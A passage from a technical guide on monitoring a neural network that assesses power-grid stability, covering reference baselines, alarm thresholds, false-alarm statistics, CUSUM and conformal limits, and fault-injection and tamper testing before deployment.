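| Batching, which processes several inputs together | The number of threads, and sometimes the kernels | Fix the batch size or record every size in use |
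| Automatic kernel selection, which times several kernels and keeps the fastest | The chosen kernels, even between two builds of the same model | Build the model once, sign the result and reuse it |

Some frameworks also compile kernels at runtime. Lindenmeier and colleagues note that a control-flow graph built before deployment cannot include these kernels, and they leave the problem to future work. For a grid model, it is easier to turn off runtime compilation and compile every kernel in advance.

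A harmless path change can also alter the answer slightly, because it can change the order of additions and computers round after each one. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Such differences rarely matter, but they could reverse an answer when p is very close to one half, or change which exit the program takes.

*Energy-efficient operation of neural operators for virtual sensing* (2026) gives sufficient conditions for keeping outputs identical. The program must do the same arithmetic in the same order with fixed numerical settings, and each step must read the intended values. Any reused result must stay valid for every permitted input. The procedure compares the complete output with a saved reference before the model enters service, then checks the settings while it runs. After an update, an operator could make the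 same comparison by replaying a fixed set of grid readings. If the execution path has changed but the outputs match bit for bit, the update is probably harmless, although the replay is unlikely to contain an attacker's trigger.

These changes cause trouble more often when the log is more detailed. A log of layers and named branches usually stays the same after a driver update, but a log of individual kernels may change. For the example network, it makes sense to check the layers and branches on every inference and to keep a separate list of kernels for each approved software version.

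## Choosing the reference data and keeping it current

Engineers build the baseline from recorded inferences, which need to cover every condition in which the model has to work. Last month's recordings are the easiest source for the example network, but if last month was a mild April with every line in service, the monitor will flag much of the model's activity in July. The operator must also renew the reference data as the grid, the sensors and the model change.

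### What should count as normal

An inference belongs in the baseline if the model is meant to handle the grid condition involved and answered correctly. *Outside the Box* (2019), an early paper on activation ranges for image classifiers, notes that leaving misclassified inputs out of the reference data reduced missed detections.

| Condition | What to include | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Season and load | Overnight minimum to record peak, in each season | Recordings |
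| Generation mix | Windy nights with few conventional generators running, still evenings without solar power | Recordings and simulation |
| Maintenance outages | Each planned outage, and pairs that may overlap | Mostly simulation |
| Rare disturbances | Storms, tripped lines, the seconds after a short circuit | Mostly simulation |

The baseline most needs recordings of critical states, but records contain few of them because grids run in stable conditions most of the time, as Giraud, Charles and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Dataset Generation Toolbox for Dynamic Security Assessment*. Data from another grid are a poor substitute. *EvEMTBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that control protective equipment, warns that good results on one grid do not show how a model will behave with another layout or set of sensors.

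Sabot, Labeau and Henneaux (2025), in *Towards Probabilistic Dynamic Security Assessment and Enhancement of Large Power Systems*, describe how to simulate credible grid states:

1. Use weather data to generate many possible years of hourly demand and renewable output, with equipment outages. Preserve the links between regions, because a cold, windless spell affects neighbouring areas together.
2. Run a market model to decide which power stations operate in each hour.
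3. Adjust each hour so that the grid would stay within its limits after losing any one element, as real operators would.
4. Save each hour as a snapshot.

For the example network, engineers would convert each snapshot into 80 sensor readings, add realistic measurement error, run the model and record its activations. This takes little computing. Checking the model's answers takes far more, because each check requires simulating the disturbance. In a study of the French grid cited by Sabot and colleagues, almost 20 million such simulations took 23 hours on 10,000 processor cores. The operator could check a random sample from each condition and leave out any condition in which the model does poorly.

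Engineers should also draw the baseline's states in proportion to how likely they are, or weight them accordingly, because a percentile limit is supposed to exclude a fixed share of normal inferences. Training sets usually contain many difficult cases, and Giraud and colleagues deliberately generate states near the boundary between secure and insecure operation. This helps a model learn the boundary, but it distorts a baseline.

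Simulated readings may also differ unintentionally from real ones. A simple test is to simulate some hours that the operator has on record and compare the model's activations on the simulated and real readings. If the activations differ clearly, the simulator needs work before its storm data is added to the baseline.

### Why a storm looks like a fault

Operators need the model most during a storm or after a line fault, when the grid is close to its limits. The model's activations also look least like the rest of the record during those hours. If engineers leave storms out of the baseline, the monitor will flag the model just when operators rely on it. But widening a single set of ranges to include storms makes the monitor more likely to miss a manipulated reading on a calm day.

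The overall false-positive rate can conceal this problem. Suppose that storms take up 2% of the year, and that the monitor flags 30% of normal inferences during storms and 0.4% at other times. The overall rate is

0.02 × 30% + 0.98 × 0.4% ≈ 1%,

which looks acceptable on paper. The operator should therefore measure the rate for storms separately.

A baseline cannot show whether an unusual input is harmless, because that depends on whether the model's answer is still right. *Learning to Test* (Zheng, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compares ways to detect when a change in conditions makes a system unstable. On a simulated spring and a simulated pendulum, a test that only compared new inputs with old ones flagged harmless changes every time. The paper's own method, which first learned which aspects of the inputs affect stability, flagged them in 13% to 14% of runs, against a target of 10%.

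On a simulated 39-bus grid, the simple test rarely raised a false alarm but missed instability in 18% of runs, compared with 1% for the learned method. However, the experiment only varied the share of unstable cases and included no new kind of storm. The learned method also evaluates inputs in batches and needs labelled examples of instability, so it could not check the example network second by second. The results are still a good reason to use simulated storms with known answers.

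### One baseline or one per operating regime

An operating regime is a recurring state of the grid, such as a winter peak with every line in service. A single baseline for all regimes is easy to maintain and has the most data, but it misses behaviour that is normal in another regime and abnormal in the current one. For example, an attacker could replay July's sensor readings in January. The activations would fit a baseline that includes July, even one with a separate box of normal values for each season, unless the monitor also took the date into account.

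A baseline for each regime would catch this, but it has weaknesses of its own:

- Some regimes have little data, so their limits are unreliable.
- The grid spends time between regimes, for example while the evening load rises.
- A new combination of conditions has no baseline at all.
- False readings can select the baseline that accepts them, unless the monitor takes the regime from independent sources such as the calendar and the outage schedule.

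The number of baselines also grows quickly. Four seasons, three load levels, three generation mixes and two outage states make 72 regimes, or 144 baselines if "stable" and "unstable" answers have separate ones. A large grid may need many models, each with its own set of baselines. *Revisiting data-driven dynamic security assessment with a tabular foundation model* (2026) describes training and updating hundreds or thousands of separate classifiers as cumbersome.

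The closest measured comparison is in TERMon, which tested a single baseline against a separate one for each predicted class. The separate baselines helped with some manipulated images but not with corrupted weights. If regimes behave like classes, which nobody seems to have tested on a grid model, one broad baseline is enough for corrupted weights. The operator could run it all the time and add perhaps six regime baselines where data are plentiful. Having grid engineers define these regimes is better than using clustering software. Sabot and colleagues caution that clustering grid states requires choosing the number of clusters in advance and introduces an error that is very hard to quantify.

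### How many inferences are enough

With TERMon's eight features and a false-positive budget of 1%, each limit should exclude 0.0625% of normal inferences, or one in 1,600. A sample of 1,600 independent inferences would contain one value beyond a given limit on average, but 37% of such samples would contain none. With 16,000 inferences, the average rises to ten, and the share a limit actually excludes will typically differ from the intended 0.0625% by about a third of that figure. With 160,000, it will typically differ by about a tenth. An operator monitoring all 97 values of the example network would need 194,000 independent inferences to expect ten values beyond each limit.

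Consecutive inferences are correlated, so the effective sample is much smaller than the 86,400 inferences the model runs each day. The table applies the correction from the early-exit example, n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ).

| Correlation ρ | Effective inferences per day | Time to collect 1,600 | Time to collect 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86,400 | 27 minutes | 4.4 hours |
| 0.9 | 4,547 | 8.4 hours | 3.5 days |
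| 0.99 | 434 | 3.7 days | 37 days |
| 0.999 | 43 | 37 days | 370 days |

The formula is designed for averages, so it is only a rough guide for rare extremes. It also assumes that the correlation fades steadily, but real grids repeat daily and yearly patterns. A year of recordings contains millions of inferences but only one winter and perhaps two or three severe cold spells. More years of recordings or simulated winters would help, but more frequent measurements would not.

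Treating correlated inputs as independent can cause too many false alarms. In *ConfGuard*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) monitored predictions of how long simulated jet engines would last. Each input covered 30 operating cycles and shared 29 of them with the next. When they set the limit as if the inputs were independent, the monitor flagged 14% of normal inputs instead of the intended 5%. Part of the excess arose because each check also depended on which earlier inputs the monitor had accepted.

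In one study, researchers treated each engine's whole history as one sample and set the monitor's threshold using the share of inputs it flagged in each history. This lowered the rate of flagged inputs to 2.7%. For a target rate r, the method needs at least 1/r − 1 histories, which is 19 for 5% and 99 for 1%. A grid operator could use whole days or weather spells as samples if they are roughly independent and resemble future conditions. The guarantee applies to the average across histories, so a single bad day could still produce far more flags.

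### When the model itself goes out of date

A model can become less accurate even while its behaviour still matches the baseline perfectly. Using only simulations, *Intelligent Domain Adaptation for Power System Transient Stability Assessment* measured how much accuracy a stability model loses when the grid changes, and how much of that loss an update recovers.

| Test grid | Change | Accuracy before the change | After, same model | After, updated model |
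|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39-bus | One bus and its three lines disconnected | 98.2% | 88.9% | 97.8% |
| 39-bus | All loads raised to 130% | 98.2% | 89.5% | 97.9% |
| 162-bus | Three elements out of service | 98.6% | 83.9% | 98.5% |
| Nordic | Two elements out of service | 98.0% | 81.9% | 97.8% |

On the Nordic grid, the model that had not been updated missed about 22% of unstable cases. The paper's updating method gained 8 to 16 percentage points over leaving the model unchanged, while the headline gain of 0.5% to 5% is relative to other methods. The changes tested were sudden and large, so these figures do not show how fast a model's accuracy declines in ordinary service.

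After such a change, a good monitor should flag many inferences because the model is wrong more often. Engineers should check the model's answers against simulations, and update the model if necessary, before they add the new conditions to the baseline. Adding those conditions just to stop the flags would suppress a correct warning.

On the 39-bus grid, the update method needed 645 new simulated cases and 41 minutes to exceed 96% accuracy, while training from scratch needed 8,600 cases and more than eight hours. The choice of method matters because ordinary fine-tuning on the new cases steadily reduced accuracy in the old conditions. After any update, the operator should test the model in both old and new conditions, especially if the old ones will return, as when a line is out for maintenance.

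### Baselines that update themselves

A monitor that adjusted its own baseline would save work. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) tested this with the activations of simulated robots. A monitor that kept learning raised false alarms on 8% to 9% of successful runs, compared with 8% to 23% for a fixed one. But when several changes occurred together, the learning monitor's false alarm rate rose to between 19% and 37%.

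A more serious problem is that the monitor may learn a fault as normal. Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, analysed a common rule that adjusts the limit q after every inference:

q_new = q + η(e − α).

Here e is 1 if the monitor flagged the inference and 0 if it did not, α is the target share of flags, and η sets how fast the limit adjusts. With α = 1% and η = 0.01, each flag raises the limit by 0.0099 and each unflagged inference lowers it by 0.0001. In the long run, the monitor flags about 1% of inferences whether or not there is a fault.

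Atarmla shows that a fault that permanently raises the anomaly score by 0.5, such as a drifting clock, produces about 0.5/η = 50 extra flags in total before the limit has risen to match. If the score rises suddenly, the 50 flags come close together and someone may notice. If it rises over a week, they are spread among about 6,000 ordinary flags, and the flag rate goes from 1% to 1.008%. The exact figures assume independent noise, which grid data do not have, but the limit would follow a slow fault in the same way.

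Atarmla also proves that if any monitor relies on the score alone and must tolerate natural drift up to a certain speed, it cannot reliably detect a fault that shifts the score up to twice as fast. For example, if the score naturally falls by one unit a day and a fault adds two, the result looks exactly like a natural rise of one unit a day. Telling the two cases apart requires other information, such as a second sensor or a simulation.

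It is safer to keep the baseline fixed while the monitor runs and to change it only after a review. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) also freezes its reference data before monitoring starts, because its statistical tests would otherwise be invalid.

### Rebuilding the baseline

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| Retrained model | Discard the old limits and build new ones |
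| New line, power station or large customer | Simulate the changed grid and check the model's accuracy, then update the model or add the new states |
| Replaced or recalibrated sensor | Compare it with neighbouring sensors before using its data |
| Software or driver update | Replay a fixed set of readings and keep the activation limits if the results agree to within rounding |
| No known change | Review the baseline once a year |

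Retraining makes the old limits useless even if accuracy stays the same, because a neuron that responded to high load may now respond to something else. The operator should therefore store the reference readings as well as the activations. A year of readings takes about 10 GB, and the operator can run a selection of them through the new model within minutes to set new limits.

Several precautions make it harder for a fault to enter the new baseline:

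- Hold new recordings for a month before using them, so that engineers have time to discover a problem and discard the affected data.
- Use only periods in which the weight hashes matched, the measurement residuals were normal and the sampled simulations agreed with the model.
- Compare the new limits with the oldest version that used the same model, as well as the latest. A limit that moves by 2% a month never looks alarming, but after two years it has moved by 61%.
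- Keep a set of simulated inferences in every baseline. An attacker who manipulates sensors cannot change these, so a limit that moves only in the recorded data needs an explanation.

When engineers update the baseline, someone has to review a sample of the flagged inferences and put the harmless ones back. If every flagged inference were dropped, and each baseline excluded 1% of the normal inferences left by the previous one, the tenth would exclude almost 10% of all normal inferences. *Into the Unknown* (2020) used a similar arrangement for image classifiers, in which a person identified unfamiliar inputs before the monitor learned them. It also suggested that time-critical applications delay updates until less critical periods. For a grid, that would mean not changing the baseline during a storm.

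At least two people besides the engineer who built the baseline should approve it. A grid engineer can confirm that the conditions were legitimate, and a security specialist can check where the data came from. They should receive a list of the limits that changed, with a reason for each, and sign the approved file as they would a new model. Without these checks, an intruder could disable the monitor by widening its limits.

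Old versions of the baseline need little storage, since the upper and lower limits for 97 values take up less than 1 kB. Each version needs a record of its dates, its approvers, the reference data and the hash of the model it belongs to. For the first few weeks, the operator can run the old and new baselines side by side and examine the inferences on which they disagree. If the model has changed as well, the old model has to run alongside the new one, because the old limits apply only to its activations. If engineers later discover a fault that began months earlier, they can replay the stored readings through the older versions to find out when the baseline stopped flagging it.

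## Setting thresholds and limiting false alarms

A threshold determines how unusual an inference must be before the monitor flags it. The example network makes 86,400 inferences a day, so a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of them raises 864 false alarms a day, more than a control room could investigate. The operator should therefore first decide how many alarms its staff can handle, then set the threshold to match.

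### How many alarms a control room can handle

The usual targets for alarm rates come from the American standard ISA-18.2, its international counterpart IEC 62682, and EEMUA 191, a guide from a British association of industrial equipment users. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) summarises them. Each operator's console should receive about one alarm per ten minutes on average, or 144 a day. Two per ten minutes is "sub-optimal", and anything above that is poor. No ten-minute period should have more than ten alarms.

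These targets are for large process plants, such as refineries, and the IChemE Safety Centre advises other industries to adjust them. Its summary also predates the current editions of two of the documents, IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022) and the fourth edition of EEMUA's guide (2024), so operators should check the figures in those editions. The electricity industry uses similar numbers, though. *Improvements in Transmission Control Center Alarm Management Practices* (Bhatt, Patel and colleagues, 2017) gives 150 alarms a day as acceptable for transmission control centres and 300 as the most that is manageable. Slides from a conference held by NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, also put the limit at 300.

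Bhatt and colleagues analysed six months of alarms at one switching desk of FirstEnergy, an American utility, and reported an average of 786 a day and a peak of 6,467. The desk was in an alarm flood, meaning ten or more alarms in ten minutes, 26.3% of the time. The reported average may be too low, because their total of 275,565 alarms in 181 days works out at about 1,520 a day. A single device caused more than a tenth of the alarms, and a badly tuned AI monitor could easily become another such source.

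The targets seem reasonable for AI models, because an alarm about a model probably takes much longer to deal with than one about, say, a full tank. The NERC slides allow at least a few minutes for an operator to decide whether an alarm is real, work out what to do, do it and watch the result. That is much longer than the 19 to 26 seconds per alarm that professional operators took in an experiment described in Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, where a queue began to form only at 30 alarms per ten minutes.

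ISA's *Alarm Monitoring, Assessment, and Audit* (2022) defines an alarm as a signal of a malfunction or abnormal condition "requiring a timely response". HSE, the British safety regulator, adds in *Why is alarm management an issue?* that every alarm should have a defined response. A single flag on one inference rarely meets this standard. Most flags should therefore go to a log or to an automatic check, and only strong evidence should reach an operator as an alarm.

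### From alarms to a false-positive rate

Suppose that the operator allows the monitor one false alarm a week. This is about 0.1% of the 1,008 alarms that the target permits each console in that time, and it seems reasonable for an alarm that may take hours to investigate. If every flag raised an alarm, the permitted false-positive rate would be

1 / (7 × 86,400) = 1 / 604,800 ≈ 0.00017%.

TERMon, the range-based monitor for an image classifier, had a false-positive rate of 1.03%. On the example network, that rate would produce about 890 false flags a day, six times the target for all alarms at a console. The rate was measured on 8,000 test images, so sampling error alone could put the daily count anywhere from about 700 to 1,080.

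The operator could widen the limits until only one normal inference in 604,800 fell outside them, but working out where to set them would take a lot of data. The operator would need about six million independent normal inferences to expect ten beyond a single limit. If consecutive inferences have a correlation of 0.99, a day of recordings is equivalent to only 434 independent inferences, and collecting six million would take 38 years. With wider limits, the monitor would also miss more faults, especially subtle ones such as a drifting sensor.

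### Why almost every flag is false

When faults are rare, even an accurate monitor raises mostly false flags. Let π be the share of inferences that are faulty, d the share of faulty inferences that the monitor flags, and f its false-positive rate. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a flagged inference is faulty:

P(faulty | flag) = dπ / [dπ + f(1 − π)].

Suppose that one inference in 100,000 is faulty. With TERMon's mean detection rate for harmful weight corruption, 88.1%, and its false-positive rate of 1.03%, the result is

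(0.881 × 0.00001) / (0.881 × 0.00001 + 0.0103 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.09%.

The model makes about 0.86 faulty inferences a day, and the monitor flags 0.76 of them along with 890 normal ones. An engineer would have to examine about 1,170 flags to find one fault. Even a monitor that caught every fault would only raise the chance that a flag is real to about 0.1%. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 113,500 normal inferences for half of all flags to be real.

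The fault rate of one in 100,000 is an assumption, and nobody seems to have measured it for a grid model. The same average could describe one isolated faulty inference every day or so, or corrupted weights that go unnoticed for one hour every 11 years. During that hour, the monitor would flag about 3,170 of the 3,600 inferences, compared with 37 in a normal hour. A single flag would still be weak evidence of a fault, but an hourly count that high would leave almost no doubt.

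### Why good test results can mislead

Precision depends on how many faulty inferences the test set contains. This is easier to see if Bayes' rule is written with odds:

odds that a flag is real = (d / f) × odds that an inference is faulty.

A flag multiplies the odds that an inference is faulty by d/f, the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate. The odds before the flag depend only on where the monitor runs. Geissler and colleagues measured a precision of 96%, or odds of 24 to 1, on test data where the odds were already 2 to 1 before any flag, so d/f must have been about 12. If one inference in 100,000 is faulty, the same detector has a precision of about 0.01%.

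Even at the earlier example's lower false-positive rate of 0.3%, precision would be only about 0.3%. A buyer should therefore ask a vendor for the detection and false-positive rates separately, then calculate precision using the buyer's own estimate of how common faults are.

Another popular measure, the AUROC, is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold. It equals the chance that a random faulty input gets a higher anomaly score than a random normal one. Its weakness is that it averages over thresholds that no control room would use. False-positive rates below 1% make up only a hundredth of the horizontal axis, so they can contribute at most 0.01 to the area.

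A monitor with a higher AUROC can catch fewer faults when the false-positive rate must be low. In an invented example, monitor A scores 80% of faults above every normal inference and scores the rest no differently from normal inferences, so its AUROC is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90. Monitor B scores every fault above 95% of normal inferences but below the top 5%, so its AUROC is 0.95. If the false-positive rate may not exceed 1%, A catches about 80% of faults and B catches none.

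In tests by Sateesan and Dushku, output entropy had an AUROC of 0.836 but caught only 2.8% of the house numbers at a false-positive rate of 1%.

### Combining flags

Persistent faults give the monitor many chances to flag them, so it can wait for several flags before it raises an alarm. TERMon's prototype uses a two-of-three rule, which raises an alarm if at least two of the last three inferences were flagged. If the monitor flags each inference with probability p, independently of the others, there are three ways to get exactly two flags, each with probability p²(1 − p), and one way to get three, with probability p³. The total is

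P = 3p²(1 − p) + p³.

For a healthy model with p = 0.0103, the probability of meeting the condition is 0.00032 per window of three inferences. The example network completes a new window every second, so about 27 windows a day would meet the condition.

Neighbouring windows overlap, so one pair of flags can satisfy the rule twice. To count separate alarms, the operator needs the probability that an alarm starts at a given inference. An alarm starts when the monitor has flagged the newest inference and exactly one of the two before it, but did not flag the inference before those three. The probability is 2p²(1 − p)², which gives about 18 false alarms a day, down from 890 but still far above one a week.

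Sateesan and Dushku also calculated the effect of a stricter four-of-six rule. By the same reasoning, an alarm starts with probability

10p⁴(1 − p)³,

because there are ten ways to place the other three flags among the five preceding inferences. For a healthy model this comes to one false alarm per 9.2 million inferences, or one every 106 days for the example network. The monitor would then stay well within its budget without any change to the limits on individual inferences.

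Requiring several flagged inferences delays the alarm. For the damaged image model that was hardest to detect, with 66.5% of its inferences flagged, the two-of-three rule would raise an alarm within twelve inferences at least 99% of the time, and the four-of-six rule 93.6% of the time. Twelve seconds is a small delay for a model that advises operators, but too long if the model's output directly controls equipment.

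A more serious drawback is that the rules almost always miss transient faults. A single manipulated input can cause only one flag, so the two-of-three rule would raise an alarm only if a false flag also occurred within two seconds before or after it, which has about a 4% chance. The four-of-six rule would require three false flags nearby.

The operator can use single flags to trigger further checks rather than alarms, for example by sending every flagged case to the full stability simulation. If each run takes ten minutes, seven computers could handle all 890 cases. The operator would learn of an error at least ten minutes late, but nobody would have to read the false flags. The monitor could still raise an immediate alarm for a value far outside its normal range, such as an activation 1,000 times the usual maximum, because a model that is working properly should never produce one.

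### When false flags come in runs

All these calculations assume that flags are independent. On a grid, false flags are likely to come in runs, just as early exits do.

Suppose the monitor's false-positive rate is still 1.03%, but each false flag has a 50% chance of being followed immediately by another. The false flags then form about 445 separate runs a day. One run in eight contains at least four flags, which is enough to trigger the four-of-six rule. The operator would get at least 56 false alarms a day instead of one every 106 days.

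Bad weather has a similar effect. In the earlier storm example, the monitor flagged 30% of normal inferences during storms and 0.4% at other times. Even if flags were independent within each period, the four-of-six rule would raise a false alarm about once every 12 years in calm weather and once every 36 seconds in a storm. The desk also receives most of its other alarms during storms. According to HPOG's *Alarm handling*, operators who face as few as ten alarms a minute in an emergency quickly abandon the alarm list.

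Real detections may also come in runs. If corrupted weights affect the model's answers only in some grid states, the monitor might flag nothing for an hour and then flag every inference. The delays calculated above could therefore be underestimates.

Spacing out the inferences can help. The operator could apply the rule to one inference a minute, so that four flags span at least three minutes. If the correlation between consecutive seconds is 0.9 and decays geometrically, it falls almost to zero after a minute. But if it starts at 0.999, it is still 0.94 after a minute, and spacing would hardly help.

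Measuring false alarms directly is more reliable. Engineers can replay months of normal recordings in their original order, including storms, and count the alarms each rule would have raised. Sateesan and Dushku acknowledge that their rules still need such a test on ordered data. They add that the designer must choose the period for counting false alarms and decide when to reset the rule after an alarm. Without a reset policy, one long storm could count as a single alarm or as hundreds.

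### Adding up weak evidence with CUSUM

A four-of-six rule forgets everything older than six inferences, so it is slow to notice a fault that raises the flag rate only slightly. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, keeps a running total instead:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + eₜ − k).

Here eₜ is 1 if the monitor flags inference t and 0 if it does not, and k is a small allowance that the monitor subtracts every time. While the model is healthy, the total keeps falling back to zero. Once the share of flags exceeds k, it climbs. To set it up, an engineer would do the following:

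1. Measure the normal flag rate on recordings that played no part in building the baseline. Here it is 1.03%.
2. Choose the smallest increase worth detecting, such as a rise to 5%.
3. Set k between the two rates. For these values, 0.025 is close to the best choice.
4. Choose a limit h, start S at zero and raise an alarm when S exceeds h. Reset S to zero once someone has dealt with the alarm.

A higher h means fewer false alarms and a longer delay. If flags are independent, the average time between false alarms is at least e^(θh) inferences, where θ is the positive solution of

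pe^(θ(1−k)) + (1 − p)e^(−θk) = 1.

With p = 0.0103 and k = 0.025, θ is about 1.604. A limit of h = 10 therefore gives at least 9.2 million inferences, or 107 days, between false alarms, almost the same interval as under the four-of-six rule.

The table compares the rules at one inference per second, again assuming independent flags. The last three columns show the average time to an alarm for three kinds of persistent fault. The monitor flags 66.5% of inferences from the damaged image model mentioned above and 13.6% of the house numbers. The third fault is a faint sensor drift, with an invented flag rate of 2%.

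| Rule | False alarms from a healthy model | Fault with 66.5% flagged | Fault with 13.6% flagged | Fault with 2% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every flag | 890 a day | 1.5 seconds | 7 seconds | 50 seconds |
| Two of three | 18 a day | 3 seconds | 36 seconds | 22 minutes |
| Four of six | One in 106 days | 7 seconds | About 9 minutes | About 8 days |
| CUSUM, k = 0.025, h = 10 | At most one in 107 days | 16 seconds | 90 seconds | About half a day |

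CUSUM detects badly corrupted weights more slowly than the four-of-six rule, but it is much faster when the evidence is weak. It suits unfamiliar grid conditions, which often last for hours but which the monitor may flag only occasionally. Like the four-of-six rule, it cannot detect a single manipulated input.

The method can also use the anomaly score, such as the Mahalanobis distance, instead of the flags. Each score then adds to the total the amount by which it exceeds a value slightly above the normal average. This can reveal a drift that raises every score a little without pushing any over the threshold.

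CUSUM depends heavily on the normal flag rate staying the same. If a change of season raises it from 1% to 3%, S grows by about 0.005 a second on a healthy model and reaches the limit h in just over half an hour. The 107-day figure also stops holding if false flags come in runs. As with the simpler rules, the operator should choose h by replaying recordings in time order, and use the formula only as a starting point.

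### Conformal thresholds

A conformal threshold takes its limit from the ranking of normal scores, so the engineer does not have to assume that they follow a bell curve or any other particular shape. The procedure is short:

1. Set aside n normal inferences that played no part in building the baseline, and calculate an anomaly score for each.
2. Choose the false-positive rate α.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This is the threshold.
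4. Flag any new inference with a higher score.

With n = 999 and α = 1%, the threshold is the 990th-lowest score. If a new normal inference is no different in kind from the other 999, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. Only ten of those places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false flag is at most 1%.

The earlier minimum of 1/α − 1 samples also applies here, because the position cannot be higher than n. A rate of one in 604,800 therefore needs at least 604,799 normal inferences. Meeting the minimum does not make the limit dependable, because the guarantee is an average over the samples the engineer might have drawn. With 99 inferences, the minimum for a rate of 1%, the threshold is the highest score, and there is a 14% chance that the true false-positive rate is more than 2%. With 9,999 inferences, the true rate will usually be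 between 0.8% and 1.2%.

The guarantee requires the old and new inferences to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Second-by-second recordings from a power grid do not meet this condition. The guarantee also covers only false alarms, so a score that ignored faults entirely would satisfy it as well as a good one.

The operator can instead treat whole days as samples and use them to set the limit h for CUSUM. It would replay each normal day with S starting at zero at midnight and take the highest value S reached as that day's score. With α = 1%, h would be the highest score from 99 normal days, or the third highest from 364. The chance of a false alarm on a new day would then be at most 1%, or fewer than four days with false alarms a year on average, no matter how strongly the seconds within a day depend on one another.

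This is probably the best of these methods for the example network, because it limits the false alarms the operator has to deal with and needs only a year of recordings. But neighbouring days share weather, so a few storms could produce all the highest peaks and push h too high for a faint drift on a calm day to reach. Separate limits for calm and stormy days would avoid this, though the operator would have to rely mainly on simulation for stormy days.

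## Testing and approving the monitor before use

A monitor with well-chosen limits can still fail in service, for example if a software update disables the hook that supplies its data. Before relying on the monitor, the operator should test it with deliberate faults, then with long recordings of normal operation, and finally on live data.

Engineers should freeze the model, the monitor and its limits before testing, and write down which results would stop deployment. Otherwise a disappointing result may tempt them to relax a requirement. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) calls for testers independent of the developers and for test data that the developers have not used. The tests should also cover every threat rated likely in the operator's safety analysis, because a monitor may detect one threat and miss another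 (Sena Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024, *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*).

The limits in this table are suggestions for the example network and do not come from a standard.

| Test | What to measure | Result that stops deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Weight and arithmetic faults | Share of answers changed, share of harmful faults detected, time to alarm | A lasting fault changes 1% of answers and escapes both the weight hash and the monitor, or an invalid number appears as "stable" |
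| Sensor drift | Size of the error when answers start to change and when the first alarm arrives | More than 1% of answers are wrong for an hour before any check raises an alarm |
| Altered code | Which check detects each change | No check detects a change |
| Replay of one year | Alarms per week, in calm weather and in storms | More than 39 false alarms in the year, or ten in any ten minutes |
| Held-out regimes | Share of wrong answers, share of those flagged | The model is wrong too often in a regime, and no alarm follows within an hour |
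| Shadow mode | Alarms, missing records, slowest answer | 20 or more false alarms in 13 weeks, an unexplained gap in the records, or an answer that takes longer than one second |

### Weight and arithmetic faults

Fault injection means damaging a copy of the model on purpose and recording what happens. For the example network, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run 10,000 sets of readings from all operating regimes through the intact model and save its answers.
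2. Flip one bit in one weight of the copy, run the same readings and count the answers that change.
3. Record whether the weight hash and the monitor each detected the fault.
4. Reload the intact weights before the next trial, so that faults do not accumulate.

The example network has 7,297 weights and offsets of 32 bits each, so 233,504 single-bit flips are possible. Testing them all takes about 17 trillion multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do within hours. The operator can therefore list every single-bit flip that changes answers undetected.

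A large model has too many bits to test each one, so engineers have to test a sample. With n independent trials, the 95% margin of error on any measured share is at most 0.98/√n, so 9,604 trials bring it down to at most one percentage point. *RTL Fault Injection of a Deployed Graph Neural Network Trigger* (2026) used this kind of worst-case margin for a neural network in a particle physics experiment, with 2,711 to 7,123 simulation runs per batch.

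Choosing the sample well reduces the number of fault injections needed. *TreeFI* (2026) uses the fact that the effect of a bit flip depends on the value it changes. For example, flipping the top exponent bit makes 0.5 enormous but turns 3.0 into almost zero. The method groups the values in each layer into ranges that react similarly, then samples from each range. On small image models, it needed substantially fewer injections than existing sampling methods.

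Tests that flip only one bit at a time are not enough. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in the circuits of a graphics processor for more than three million simulator hours. Most of the errors that flipped bits in a result flipped more than one. Other errors turned the result into zero, infinity or "not a number". The tests should include all these kinds of error.

Some faults last for a single inference and leave the weights intact. Engineers can imitate them by changing the activations while the model runs. In *RAPID-DNN* (2026), the software picks numbers in one layer at random and flips their lowest bit, a higher bit, the sign or a random bit. The remaining layers then run normally on the damaged values.

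### Sensor drift and altered code

To test for drift, engineers can take a recorded day and add a growing clock error to one measurement unit. At one microsecond per minute, the unit's angles are wrong by about 2 degrees after 100 minutes. They should repeat this for all 20 units, in both directions and at several speeds, including one so slow that the error takes a month to build up. Comparing the answers with those from the unaltered readings shows when the drift starts to matter.

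If the sensors overlap, the residual check may raise an alarm long before the monitor does. Testing each check with the others switched off is still worthwhile, because the operator needs to know what protection remains if one fails.

Altered code needs its own test. As *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) points out, simulated bit flips in weights and activations cannot reproduce faults that change the execution path. An engineer who did not build the monitor should therefore edit a copy of the program on an isolated machine. Useful edits include:

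- a branch that returns "stable" under a secret condition
- a backdoor made of ordinary arithmetic, which leaves the execution path unchanged
- a higher threshold for "unstable", such as 0.99
- a different but legitimately signed model, such as last year's
- a program that sends the monitor old activations.

The execution-path monitor should catch the first edit and will miss the second, which is acceptable if the comparison with a reference graph or the signature catches it.

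### Replay and held-out regimes

The replay should cover a full year of recorded readings in their original order. It must not include any readings used to set the baseline or the threshold.

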